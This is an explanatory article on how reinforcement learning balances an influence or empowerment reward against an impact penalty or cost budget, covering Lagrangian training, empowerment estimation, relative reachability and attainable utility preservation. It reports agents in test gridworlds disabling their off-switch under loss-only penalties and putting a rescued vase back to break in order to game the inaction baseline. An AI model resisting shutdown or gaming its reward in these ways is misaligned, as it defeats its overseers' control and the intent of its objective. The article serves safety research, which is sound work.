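# Training stability when a capability objective and an impact constraint conflict

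## The two objectives and how training combines them

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. For some agents, one term in the reward encourages gaining influence over the environment and another penalises changing it. These terms conflict, and the agent's resulting behaviour depends heavily on how the training algorithm combines them.

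A robot in a workshop might practise moving around and handling as many objects as it can before anyone gives it a job. It earns reward for reliably picking up the wrench or the hammer, and is penalised for whatever it knocks over. *Focused Skill Discovery* (Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen, 2025) uses tools like these as an illustration and defines a reward of this form. Its agent learns skills, a numbered family of behaviours that are each meant to produce a distinguishable outcome. Each skill has target variables, such as the position of the wrench. The reward for a skill is a sum of terms for controlling its targets, minus a penalty that is zero if nothing else changed and positive if something did.

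Training can maximize a capability objective minus an impact penalty. The capability objective can be ordinary task reward or influence itself, as with the empowerment measure studied in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026). The impact penalty grows with how much the agent changes its environment or its own future options. An impact constraint instead keeps measured impact within a set budget. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) suggested both the penalty and the budget for a robot that might knock over a vase because that is the fastest way to do its job.

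Few experiments have trained influence-seeking agents against an impact penalty. Most of the evidence on stability comes from safe reinforcement learning, where the agent maximises task reward while limiting an ordinary safety cost, such as time spent in a forbidden zone. The algebra is largely the same in both settings, but training may behave differently.

### Policies, returns and gradients

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, and θ stands for all the network's adjustable numbers. The return is the total reward from one run, usually with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. J_R(θ) is the policy's average return.

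The policy gradient, written g_R here, is the direction in which a small change to θ raises J_R fastest. Training estimates it from sampled runs, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats. A critic is a second network that predicts the return from a given situation. It lets training score an action by its advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that situation.

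Adding a cost requires a second version of each of these. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, which has a cost return J_C alongside J_R, a cost critic alongside the reward critic, and two advantages that training treats with opposite signs. There is also a cost gradient, g_C, which points towards higher cost. When g_R and g_C point in broadly similar directions, a step that raises reward also raises cost, at least to first order. This is normal for the workshop robot, because most ways of reaching more objects also disturb more of them.

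### The constrained problem

The standard formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a cost function added and a budget d on the expected total cost:

maximise J_R(θ) subject to J_C(θ) ≤ d.

The limit applies to an average over runs, so a robot allowed two disturbed objects per run can disturb four in one run and none in the next and still comply.

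*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if every policy that maximises reward alone would exceed the cost budget, then every policy that earns the most reward within the budget has a cost exactly equal to it (J_C = d). A training run can therefore be judged against a definite cost level, which a policy can miss from below as well as from above. The theorem covers finite problems in which the agent may use any stationary policy. A neural network that cannot represent the best policy may have its optimum at a different cost.

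An impact penalty fits this setting a little awkwardly. A CMDP cost depends on the current state, the action and the next state. Colaço Carr and colleagues define side effects as the expected number of non-target variables that differ between the first and last states of a skill, so the state must also record where the skill began, which is a minor change. The influence reward is a bigger departure. It comes from a discriminator, a network that uses the states reached to predict which skill the agent ran. Training updates the discriminator in the same loop as the policy, so J_R changes while the policy is learning to maximize it. Standard CMDP theory assumes that J_R is fixed.

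### Three ways to combine the terms

The simplest method picks a penalty weight λ in advance and maximises

J_R(θ) − λJ_C(θ).

The reward in *Focused Skill Discovery* has this form, with the weight folded into the scale of the penalty. A worked example in Bista's textbook shows the effect of λ, though its cost is network delay rather than impact. A drone that provides wireless coverage can fly to a crowded spot at high power, with a reward advantage of 5.2 and a cost advantage of 1.4, or hover, with advantages of 2.8 and 0.2. At λ = 4 the crowded spot scores 5.2 − 4 × 1.4 = −0.4 and hovering scores 2.0, so training favours hovering. At λ = 1 the scores are 3.8 and 2.6, so training favours the crowded spot. The preference changes at λ = 2, where the two scores are equal.

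This formula does not include d. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) explains that the coefficient λ sets a trade-off rather than a level of cost, so the designer can find out what level a given λ produces only by training with it. Bista similarly points out that a penalty does not guarantee avoidance, since a collision with a penalty of 100 is still worthwhile to an agent that expects to gain enough elsewhere.

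A learned multiplier brings the budget back in. Training now looks for

min over λ ≥ 0, max over θ, of J_R(θ) − λ(J_C(θ) − d).

This expression is the Lagrangian of the constrained problem, and λ is a Lagrange multiplier. In its plainest version, primal-dual training alternates two updates, with step sizes α and η:

θ ← θ + α(g_R − λg_C)

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)).

The policy takes a step on the penalised objective at the current λ. Then λ rises if the policy was over budget and falls, though never below zero, if it was under budget. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this alternating routine as the usual way to solve the problem. Ramirez and colleagues point out that setting η = 0 freezes λ and recovers the fixed weight. In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026), a study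 of heating and cooling control, the multiplier and fixed-penalty versions have the same reward when λ = 1 and differ only in whether λ can change.

Minimizing the Lagrangian over λ ≥ 0 enforces the budget. If a policy is over budget, raising λ lowers its score without limit. If it is within budget, the score is lowest at λ = 0 (or at any λ, if the policy uses exactly the whole budget), where it equals J_R. Maximizing this minimum over policies therefore recovers the constrained problem. Primal-dual training is closer to the reverse order, in which λ sets the penalty on impact and the policy responds to it. The two orders agree when the agent may use any policy and some policy is strictly within the budget, but they can differ when the policy is a neural network.

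According to *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), J_C ≤ d at any point where the multiplier λ stops changing on average, and λ is positive there only if the policy uses exactly its budget (J_C = d). The paper notes that this does not prove that training ever reaches such a point.

The remaining approach changes the policy update instead of the objective. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) replaces J_R and J_C with linear approximations around the current policy. It then takes the step that most increases the approximated reward while keeping the approximated cost within d and the new policy close to the old one. If no such step exists, it takes one chosen only to reduce cost. A cruder rule, which *SB-TRPO* (2025) lists as reward–cost switching, updates the policy to increase reward when the estimated cost is within d and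 to reduce cost when it is not.

Fan and colleagues build their step from two pieces. They strip from g_R whatever part of it lies along g_C, which leaves a direction that raises reward and, to first order, does not touch cost. Then they add a push along g_C in proportion to the gap between J_C and d, downwards if the policy is over budget and upwards if it is under. (The heating and cooling study also has a projection method, but that one corrects each action before the building receives it, using a model to predict which actions are acceptable. The policy update stays as it was.)

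These methods have similar update steps but set λ differently. Fan and colleagues show that their step equals g_R − λg_C for a particular λ, and the step that Achiam and colleagues take has the same form after rescaling. With a fixed weight, the designer chooses λ before training. With a multiplier, λ is a running total of how far the cost has been above or below its limit. With the altered updates, the algorithm recalculates λ at each step from the current gradients and cost. The multiplier's dependence on past costs is a large part of why it and the policy can keep reacting to each other without settling.

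### Four things "unstable" can mean

People use "unstable" to describe several different training problems, and a fix for one may not help with another. The examples below all involve ordinary safety costs or general theory, not impact penalties.

The cost can swing around its budget d during training. When the cost rises above d, the multiplier climbs until the cost drops well below d, then decays until the cost rises again. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) shows a simulated robot task with a cost limit of 200 in which the cost and multiplier kept oscillating throughout training. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this oscillation to delay. The multiplier first penalises too little and then overshoots badly, so the policy alternates between breaking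 the limit and being too cautious. The average cost over such a run can look acceptable, but the engineer deploys the policy from the point where training stopped, which may have either problem.

In **growing swings**, each overshoot is larger than the last. Stooke and colleagues cite a 1988 result by Platt and Barr that, in an idealised version of the two updates with continuous time and no noise, the swings die out if the reward and cost functions together have enough curvature of the right sign. Without that curvature, the guarantee no longer applies, and whether the swings hold steady or grow depends on the details of the algorithm. In practice the cost of a run has a maximum, so unlimited growth would appear in the multiplier, while the cost would swing between its extremes.

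Training can collapse to one side, so that one of the two terms no longer affects the agent's behaviour. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe zone. With a fixed penalty weight of 1, it maximised reward but violated the safety limit heavily. With a weight of 5, it minimised violations but never learned to earn any reward. For an impact penalty, the equivalent of the second outcome is an agent that does nothing, because inaction causes no disturbance.

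Training can still collapse when the multiplier, λ, is learned. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) explains that λ typically starts small and can drift when the cost estimates are poor, which leaves the policy sampling actions with high reward and high cost. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* gives a more extreme example, a one-step problem in which the cost estimate misses an unsafe action. No policy update lowers the estimated cost, so the policy stays unsafe while λ grows without limit, and a large λ is therefore not evidence that the penalty is working.

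Training can converge without oscillating, with both terms still having some effect, and still produce the wrong policy. Fan and colleagues compared their method with two others on a simulated navigation task and found that both of the others settled well inside the cost limit, with less reward. This is one task, and the comparison comes from the people proposing the rival method, so it is little evidence of how common the problem is. It does show that a flat curve is weak evidence of success, so one also has to plot the cost J_C against its limit d.

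### A one-variable example

Most of these effects already appear in a problem small enough to work by hand. An agent chooses a single number x, its amount of influence, anywhere between 0 and 2. Its impact is x as well, and the budget is x ≤ 1. The gain from influence comes in two versions:

- linear: x
- curved: 2x − x²/2

Both gains rise until x = 2, so an agent that ignored the budget would choose x = 2. The curved gain flattens out as x approaches 2. In the notation above, x corresponds to θ, the gain is J_R, the impact is J_C and d = 1. The agent maximises gain − λx when the weight is fixed. With a learned multiplier, the objective is the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of the maximum over x of gain − λ(x − 1).

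The example has no sampling noise, no neural network and no discriminator that changes during training, so any problem a method has here comes from how it combines the two terms.

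## Where the influence reward and the impact penalty come from

Influence and impact are abstract, so training needs a numerical measure of each. Most methods for measuring influence start from empowerment, a quantity from information theory, and train a network to estimate it. The two best-known impact measures compare what the agent could still achieve after acting with what it could have achieved otherwise. Both the reward and the penalty therefore concern the agent's options, and how sharply they conflict depends on how each is calculated.

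### Empowerment

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, treat empowerment as a measure of how far an agent's actions can shape what it later observes. The definition uses mutual information, written I(X; Y), which is the average amount by which observing Y reduces uncertainty about X. For an agent with skills, Bastankhah and colleagues write

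E(s₀) = max over p(z | s₀) of I(Z; S⁺ | s₀).

Here s₀ is the starting state, Z is the skill the agent runs, and p(z | s₀) is the probability that it chooses skill z. The later state S⁺ is sampled by running the skill and stopping at a random time, with early stops more likely. The maximum is over how often the agent uses each skill.

Suppose the workshop robot has four skills, each of which always ends in a different corner of the room, and let S⁺ be the final position. If the robot picks each skill with equal probability, an observer who sees the final corner can tell which of the four skills it used. The mutual information is log 4, or about 1.39 with natural logarithms. If two of the skills end in the same corner, there are only three distinguishable outcomes, and empowerment falls to log 3, or about 1.10. Adding more skills that lead to the same corners would not raise it.

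Empowerment measures how much an agent could affect the world, not how much it does. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent can work this out without acting, so a robot holding a hammer may have more empowerment than one without, even if it never hits anything. But increasing empowerment can involve changing the world. When Salge and colleagues put an empowerment-driven agent with no task in a three-dimensional block world loosely modelled on Minecraft, it rearranged the blocks to make the world more accessible to itself. Agents with different bodies left visibly different structures behind, and an impact penalty would count much of this rearrangement as damage.

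### From the definition to a reward

A training algorithm cannot usually compute empowerment directly. Written out, the mutual information is

I(Z; S⁺ | s₀) = E[log p(z | s₀, s⁺) − log p(z | s₀)],

where E[·] is an average over runs and p(z | s₀, s⁺) is the true probability that skill z was running, given where the run started and the state it reached. Finding that probability exactly would require knowing how often every skill reaches every state. So the algorithm uses a discriminator q(z | s₀, s⁺) as an estimate. Adding and subtracting log q gives

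I(Z; S⁺ | s₀) = E[log q(z | s₀, s⁺) − log p(z | s₀)] + E[KL(p ‖ q)].

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the discriminator's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the discriminator is exactly right. Dropping it leaves a lower bound on the mutual information, which the agent can maximise using the reward

r = log q(z | s₀, s⁺) − log p(z | s₀).

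With four equally likely skills, the reward is log 4, about 1.39, when the discriminator gives the right skill a probability of 1. The reward is 0 when that probability is 1/4, which is no better than chance, and −0.92 when it is 0.1.

One pass of training goes as follows:

1. Choose a skill z at random from p(z).
2. Run the policy, which takes z as an extra input, and record the states it reaches.
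3. Update the discriminator to assign a higher probability to z at those states.
4. Score the states with the reward above and update the policy to increase the total.

The next pass then starts with a slightly different policy and a slightly different reward.

*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016), or VIC, introduced a version of this loop that uses only the final state of each run. It also learns p(z), by choosing a skill more often if it earned a high reward. In *Diversity is All You Need*, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) found that learning p(z) gives more practice to skills that are already distinctive, so they improve further while the others get almost none. On a simulated running robot, VIC soon used only a handful of its skills. This collapse happens under the capability objective alone, without an impact penalty.

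Eysenbach and colleagues fixed p(z) to be uniform, so every skill keeps getting practice. Their method, DIAYN, also rewards the agent at every state instead of only at the end, and adds a bonus for acting randomly. The bonus pushes skills apart, because a skill that acts randomly near another skill is hard to recognise. They report that changing the random seed did not noticeably change the skills the agent learned. They attribute this stability to the policy and the discriminator cooperating, since both updates increase the same lower bound.

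Stable training can still maximise the wrong quantity. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) shows that one variant of VIC, which doesn't use explicitly numbered skills, has a biased reward in environments with random outcomes. Training then converges to skills with less than the maximum empowerment.

### What the influence reward ignores

Much of what an agent observes has nothing to do with its actions. Bastankhah and colleagues divide the state into three parts:

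- y, which the agent can affect, such as the position of a wrench
- w, which it cannot affect but which changes what its actions do, such as a workshop door that opens and closes on a timer
- e, which it cannot affect and which makes no difference to what it can do, such as a flickering screen on the wall

They then ask which of these the discriminator needs. They write the discriminator as q(z | φ(s₀), ψ(s⁺)), where φ and ψ are compressed descriptions of the starting state and the later state. The forward representation φ groups states that offer the same possible futures, and the backward representation ψ groups states that the agent reaches in the same ways. For example, an agent might stand beside a door that chance has left either locked or open. The same behaviour leads to both states with equal probability, so they share a backward representation. Their forward representations differ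 because the open door allows more futures.

Their main theorem is that an agent can maximise empowerment using only policies that ignore e. The future value of e contains no information about which skill is running, so it cannot help the discriminator. Reacting to e does not help either, because for any policy that does so, another ignores e and reaches the relevant states equally often. Under further assumptions, chiefly that the policy and the representations keep no more information than they need, both φ and ψ drop e entirely. The theorem does not establish that they drop w. The timed door is outside the agent's control, but it still affects where the agent can go.

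Bastankhah and colleagues added random noise to the observations in three simulated environments: a point moving through a maze, a four-legged robot, and a kitchen that the agent sees as images. Changing a real state variable affected the learned representation roughly a thousand times as much or more than changing a noise variable did. Agents that later trained on ordinary rewards did much better with these representations than with the raw noisy observations. In the maze, the invariance also held when they greatly enlarged the networks and applied no explicit pressure to discard information, so the theorem's assumptions may matter less in practice. None of the experiments included an impact penalty.

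The result still bears on the conflict. An influence reward depends on the parts of the world that the agent can change, and the agent could fairly be blamed only for disturbing those same parts. If both measures work as intended, the reward and the penalty respond to the same variables.

### Measuring impact by what the agent can still do

A simple impact penalty could count how many things moved. But a robot has to move things to do its job, and some changes matter much more than others. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the problem into two choices. One needs a baseline state s′, which represents how things would or should have been, and a deviation measure d, which scores how far the actual state is from it. With λ as the penalty weight, the agent receives

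r(s_t, a_t) − λ d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}).

Their deviation measure builds on reachability. R(x; y) is close to 1 if the agent can get from state x to state y quickly, and 0 if it cannot get there at all. Formally,

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps from x to y and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. At γ = 0.99, a state that is reliably ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90.

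One could simply penalise the agent for making the baseline state hard to reach. The trouble is that breaking one vase already makes that state unreachable, so breaking another ninety-nine costs nothing more. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states:

d_RR(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0).

Each further broken vase rules out more states, so the penalty keeps growing.

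Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces states with tasks. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect on task i if it took action a now and then did its best. With ∅ as the action of doing nothing,

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

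R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s).

SCALE(s) is usually the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅), so the penalty is a fraction of what the agent could achieve by waiting. Random tasks can work because major damage tends to affect many tasks at once. In the gridworld where Turner and colleagues varied the number of random reward functions, five were enough.

Relative reachability penalises only losses, because of the max(…, 0) in its formula. Turner and colleagues made AUP penalise gains as well, because an agent that expects someone to switch it off can gain a great deal of ability by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not penalise that gain. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with an inaction baseline, which compares the agent with one that never acted. Agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while those penalised for all changes did not.

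This choice determines whether an influence-seeking agent is penalized for gaining new options. Under relative reachability, the workshop robot can unlock a cupboard to reach more tools without penalty, as long as it closes off nothing else. AUP counts the new access itself as impact, so the influence reward and the penalty conflict even when the robot breaks nothing.

Krakovna and colleagues also discuss empowerment directly. An agent that maximises it has a reason to avoid irreversible damage, since damage usually removes options, but also a reason to interfere with other people's activities. Penalising a drop in empowerment would not solve this, because empowerment depends on how many outcomes the agent can bring about, not which ones. An agent that destroyed a plate of sushi and put a vase in its place might have the same empowerment as before.

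Turner and colleagues trace the more direct idea of penalising empowerment itself to Amodei and colleagues. This penalty would be useless when combined with an empowerment reward, because empowerment minus λ times empowerment is (1 − λ) times empowerment. The agent would seek as much influence as possible for any λ below 1 and as little as possible for any λ above 1.

### Choosing a baseline

The baseline can cause bad behaviour of its own. Researchers have mainly used three:

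| Baseline | What the current state is compared with | Behaviour it can encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The state when the run began | Blocking changes that other people or natural processes would cause |
| Inaction | The state that would exist if the agent had never acted | Undoing a useful result after collecting the reward |
| Stepwise inaction | The state that would exist if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Leaving a hazard in place, because removing it later earns nothing back |

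Krakovna and colleagues built small grid environments to test for these problems. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent only has to reach a goal square. With the starting-state baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility led the agent to take the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, which is an irreversible change. In another, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation under the inaction baseline. The agent rescued the vase, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt to break.

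In both cases the agent did worse with the penalty than without it. On a scale from 0 (undesired behaviour) to 1 (desired behaviour), the agent without a penalty scored 0.8 with the sushi and 0.98 with the vase, while the agents described above scored 0. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain this, because Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 for every combination and kept the best one. They judged the weights by a performance score that the agent never saw and that a designer in the real world would not have.

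The stepwise baseline passed both tests. It penalises each action once, when the agent takes it, so the agent has nothing to gain by undoing its work later. On its own, the baseline misses delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks several steps after the agent puts it on a conveyor belt. The usual remedy is to simulate what would happen if the agent took the action and then did nothing, and to compare this with a simulation in which it skipped the action as well.

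Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argue that the stepwise baseline goes too far because it removes the agent's incentive to prevent harm it has set in motion. In their example, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, which would let the wind knock over a vase. The simulation predicts the broken vase, so the agent is penalized as soon as it opens the door. Closing the door behind it would save the vase but would not cancel the penalty. They also note that doing nothing is not always safe. If the agent is driving on a motorway, inaction means a crash, which is a poor standard for judging its other actions.

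Their remaining objection, which bears directly on training, is that almost any action in a chaotic environment eventually changes a great deal, so every action gets a large penalty. The agent then does nothing unless λ is small, but a λ small enough to let it act may make the penalty too weak to prevent real harm. A designer who starts with a high λ and lowers it in steps may jump from an agent that does nothing to one that is unsafe.

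(The side-effect count in *Focused Skill Discovery* has a starting-state baseline, which is reasonable when the agent is the only thing that moves.)

### What the AUP experiments found

The AUP experiments test an actual impact penalty, but against ordinary task reward, not influence.

Turner and colleagues (2019) used five small gridworlds in which the agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and blocking a pallet unrelated to its task. By default, the agent used 30 random auxiliary reward functions and λ = 0.67. A version that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the environment behaved correctly in all five. A version that learned by trial and error failed only with the off-switch, where the effect of its action came too late for a one-step comparison to capture.

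In these gridworlds, λ becomes too large above 1. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. The agent can then achieve nothing on any auxiliary task, so PENALTY equals SCALE and the goal is worth 1 − λ in total. This total is 0.33 at the default λ and negative when λ exceeds 1, in which case the agent never went to the goal. In the crate environment, small values of λ led to side effects.

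Gridworlds like these have a few dozen states. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. At the time, Wainwright and Eckersley thought that impact measures such as AUP needed more research before anyone could use them in environments this large and changeable.

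Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, made AUP work there by training in stages. For the first 100,000 steps, the agent moved at random and a network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, a second network learned the Q-function for that reward. Turner and colleagues then froze that network and trained a new policy on the AUP reward for 3.9 million steps, steadily raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1.

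They raised λ gradually so that the agent would first learn the task and then find ways to do it with less disturbance. They explain that if the penalty is too large at the start, the agent doesn't have time to adapt and avoids the penalty by doing nothing. The schedule is a way to avoid this collapse without a budget or a learned multiplier.

The agent earned its reward by building or removing patterns of cells. Its side effects were measured on fragile green patterns nearby, which were not part of the reward. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

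| Task | Reward with AUP | Side effects with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | Somewhat higher | 28% of the unpenalised level |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% of the unpenalised level | 39% |

In two of the tasks, the agent earned more reward with the penalty than without it. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have guided learning in a useful direction, though they did not establish this. They also tried a simpler penalty on any difference from the starting state. It often prevented more side effects when the environment was otherwise still, but when new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing.

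The size of the benefit is uncertain. In a separate set of runs on the easy building task, the same default settings left just over half of the side effects, compared with 28% in the main experiment. Results varied with the randomly generated levels, and Turner and colleagues tested the agents on their training levels. The agent became more cautious when the final value of λ was 0.5, and it stopped moving altogether at higher values. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards instead of one made the results worse, which surprised the researchers.

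### Adjusting λ after training

In all of these experiments, the designer chose λ or its schedule in advance. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a way to adjust it while the agent is in use. They keep AUP's sum of differences from a default action, but allow any scoring functions in place of the Q_i, such as the opinions of smaller AI models. At each step the agent takes the action with the highest value of

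U(s, a) − λ Σ_i |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|,

where U is its own estimate of how good the action is, the q_i are the scoring functions, and a₀ is the default. It then observes a loss between 0 and 1, for instance 1 if it did harm and 0 if it did not, and updates

λ ← λ + η(loss − target).

This has the same form as the multiplier update in primal-dual training, except that it uses the observed loss instead of J_C and a target rate instead of the budget.

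Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss approaches the target or stays below it, whatever situations the agent meets. The argument is short. Over T steps the changes in λ add up, so the average loss exceeds the target by exactly (final λ − initial λ)/(ηT). The final λ cannot be very large. Above some level λ̄ the penalty outweighs any possible benefit, so the agent always takes the default action, which they assume is harmless, and λ starts to fall. A single step can overshoot λ̄ by at most η, which gives

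average loss ≤ target + (λ̄ − λ₀ + η)/(ηT).

For example, if λ̄ = 1, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, the average can exceed the target by at most 0.11 after 100 steps and 0.011 after 1,000.

The proof assumes a default action that never causes a loss, which a car on a motorway does not have. It also assumes that every other action differs from the default on at least one score, because no value of λ can rule out a harmful action with the same scores as the default. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so Overman and Bayati do not recommend the method for rare catastrophes.

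One experiment compared AUP with an adjustable λ to fixed-λ AUP in a gridworld where the agent had to cross land inhabited by eight species, which were plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. With settings that gave both methods almost the same rate of harmful steps, about 22.5%, the adjustable version earned more reward (70 against 62). Its rate of harm also varied much less between random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points against 1.3. The fixed λ could not respond to the seasons, and in winter the fixed-λ agent stood still for up to 33 steps at a time.

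This is good evidence that one λ does not suit all conditions, but we can infer little from it about training stability. The agent's scores stayed fixed throughout, so its behaviour adapted fully to each new λ at the next step, whereas a policy in training adapts gradually.

### Both signals change during training

The influence reward changes during training because the correct discriminator output depends on the current policy. If the policy sends one skill to a new part of the room, the discriminator has not yet been trained on that skill being there, so the reward may be low even though the behaviour is more distinctive than before. The KL term in the derivation above equals the average amount by which the reward is too low. As the discriminator trains on the new behaviour, the reward rises without any change in what the agent does.

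The impact penalty, by contrast, changes because the agent's estimates change. AUP's true Q-values depend on the environment and the auxiliary tasks, not on the policy the agent is learning. Turner and colleagues (2019) used this to prove that the AUP reward converges even when the agent learns the auxiliary Q-functions at the same time as its main task. The proof covers small environments where the agent can store a separate value for every state and action and tries all of them indefinitely, but it does not cover neural networks. Krakovna and colleagues' method initially treats every state as unreachable from every other, then updates its reachability estimates as the agent discovers routes.

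A designer can keep the penalty fixed by training its network first and then freezing it, as in SafeLife. This does not work for the discriminator, because there are no skills to recognise until the policy has started to learn them. Freezing the penalty network is also likely to cause problems for influence-seeking agents. The influence reward encourages the policy to reach new states, where the penalty may be badly wrong because the network was trained only on states that earlier behaviour reached. The SafeLife experiments do not show how serious this would be, because their agents had an ordinary task.

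The discriminator and the policy can still cooperate when the signals change during training. If the penalty is frozen and λ is fixed, the discriminator does not affect the penalty, so both learners' updates increase the same quantity, influence minus λ times impact. They therefore still cooperate in the way Eysenbach and colleagues describe. A learned multiplier ends this cooperation because its updates lower the quantity that the policy's updates raise.

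## What happens when influence-seeking and an impact penalty are trained together

Even with a frozen penalty and a fixed λ, a policy may be unable to do well on both terms, depending largely on which parts of the environment each term measures. If influence and impact are the same quantity, the agent can't increase one without increasing the other. If they concern separate variables, it can often gain full influence without incurring any penalty. Most environments fall between these two cases.

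### When both terms measure the same quantity

When an agent is trained to maximize its empowerment and the penalty is λ times that same empowerment, the gradient is (1 − λ) times what it would be without the penalty. Raising λ from 0 to 0.9 therefore makes plain gradient steps one-tenth as large without changing their direction, and raising it above 1 reverses them.

In the one-variable example with the linear gain, the objective is (1 − λ)x. The agent chooses x = 2 for every λ below 1 and x = 0 for every λ above 1. At λ = 1 all choices score 0, so in a real training run the choice would depend on sampling noise. Therefore, no fixed value of the weight λ keeps x at the budget of 1.

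### Rewarding some variables and penalising the rest

Colaço Carr and colleagues avoid this by rewarding each skill only for its own target variables. The reward for skill z over a run h is

r(z, h) = Σ_{i ∈ V_z} r_i(z, h^i) − ℓ(h).

V_z is the skill's set of target variables, h^i is the history of variable i alone, and ℓ is a penalty on changes to all the other variables. In the version based on VIC, each target variable has a separate discriminator d_i, which sees only that variable's first and last values:

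r_i = log d_i(z | s_0^i, s_T^i) − log p(z | s_0^i).

The discriminator for a wrench cannot use a broken vase to identify a skill, so breaking the vase adds nothing to the agent's reward and incurs the impact penalty.

The penalty is a weighted distance between the non-target variables' starting and later values. Each weight is λ divided by the largest possible change in that variable, so a complete change to one variable adds λ to the penalty. Colaço Carr and colleagues used λ = 10 with VIC and DIAYN. With 16 equally likely skills, the reward for being recognisable is at most log 16, or about 2.8, which is less than the penalty of 10 for a complete change to one non-target variable. The agents still did not become inactive, because a skill could usually control its target and leave the other variables unchanged.

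The experiments used three gridworlds. In all three, the agent had 16 skills, each with one target, and a tenth of its moves went in the wrong direction.

- **FourRooms** has four tools to pick up.
- **ForageWorld** has two resources to collect and three plants, which the agent destroys permanently if it walks over them.
- **MudWorld** has a treasure that the agent can reach only by getting muddy. A muddy agent leaves tracks until it washes in a puddle.

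The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for every state and action instead of using a neural network. Besides VIC and DIAYN, Colaço Carr and colleagues modified a method called LSD, which rewards a skill for travelling far in its own direction, and used λ = 2 for it. In many of the resulting skills, the agent picked up an object and then walked back to where it had started. The agent's own position is a non-target variable for those skills, so ending anywhere else incurs a penalty.

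In FourRooms, Colaço Carr and colleagues measured how many different states an agent could reach by running several skills in a row. This coverage score rose from 0.35 to 1.86 for VIC (5.3 times), from 0.62 to 1.69 for DIAYN (2.7 times) and from 0.61 to 1.84 for LSD (3.0 times). The side-effect penalty itself probably contributed little to these gains. *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Stone and colleagues, 2024) introduced DUSDi, which also assigns variables to skills but penalises side effects differently, and its skills covered about as many states.

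The penalty mattered more when the agents later used their skills in tasks. In ForageWorld, the true task was to collect resources without destroying plants, but in one test the agents earned a proxy reward that ignored the plants. In MudWorld, the proxy reward ignored the tracks. Agents with focused skills still did well on the true task, while agents with DUSDi skills or unmodified skills maximised the proxy at the expense of the true task. This second stage of training had no penalty, so the agents with focused skills avoided damage because they had already learned skills that avoided it.

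Colaço Carr and colleagues also varied λ in MudWorld, with 50 random seeds. At λ = 0 the agents could not accomplish the task. Performance generally improved as λ rose, then fell slightly when λ became too large. This is good evidence that influence and a real impact penalty can coexist in training. It is weaker evidence about stability, because the agents used a table of values, which avoids many of the problems that neural networks have, and because they measured success on a later task, not whether the two terms settled.

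### When one variable cannot change without another

Variables are entangled when changing one tends to change another. In MudWorld, for example, no skill can take the treasure without getting muddy, and washing in the puddle leaves more muddy cells behind, so the treasure skill always incurs some penalty. A high λ did only slight harm, probably because a few muddy cells are a small part of that variable's range, so the penalty for them is a small fraction of λ.

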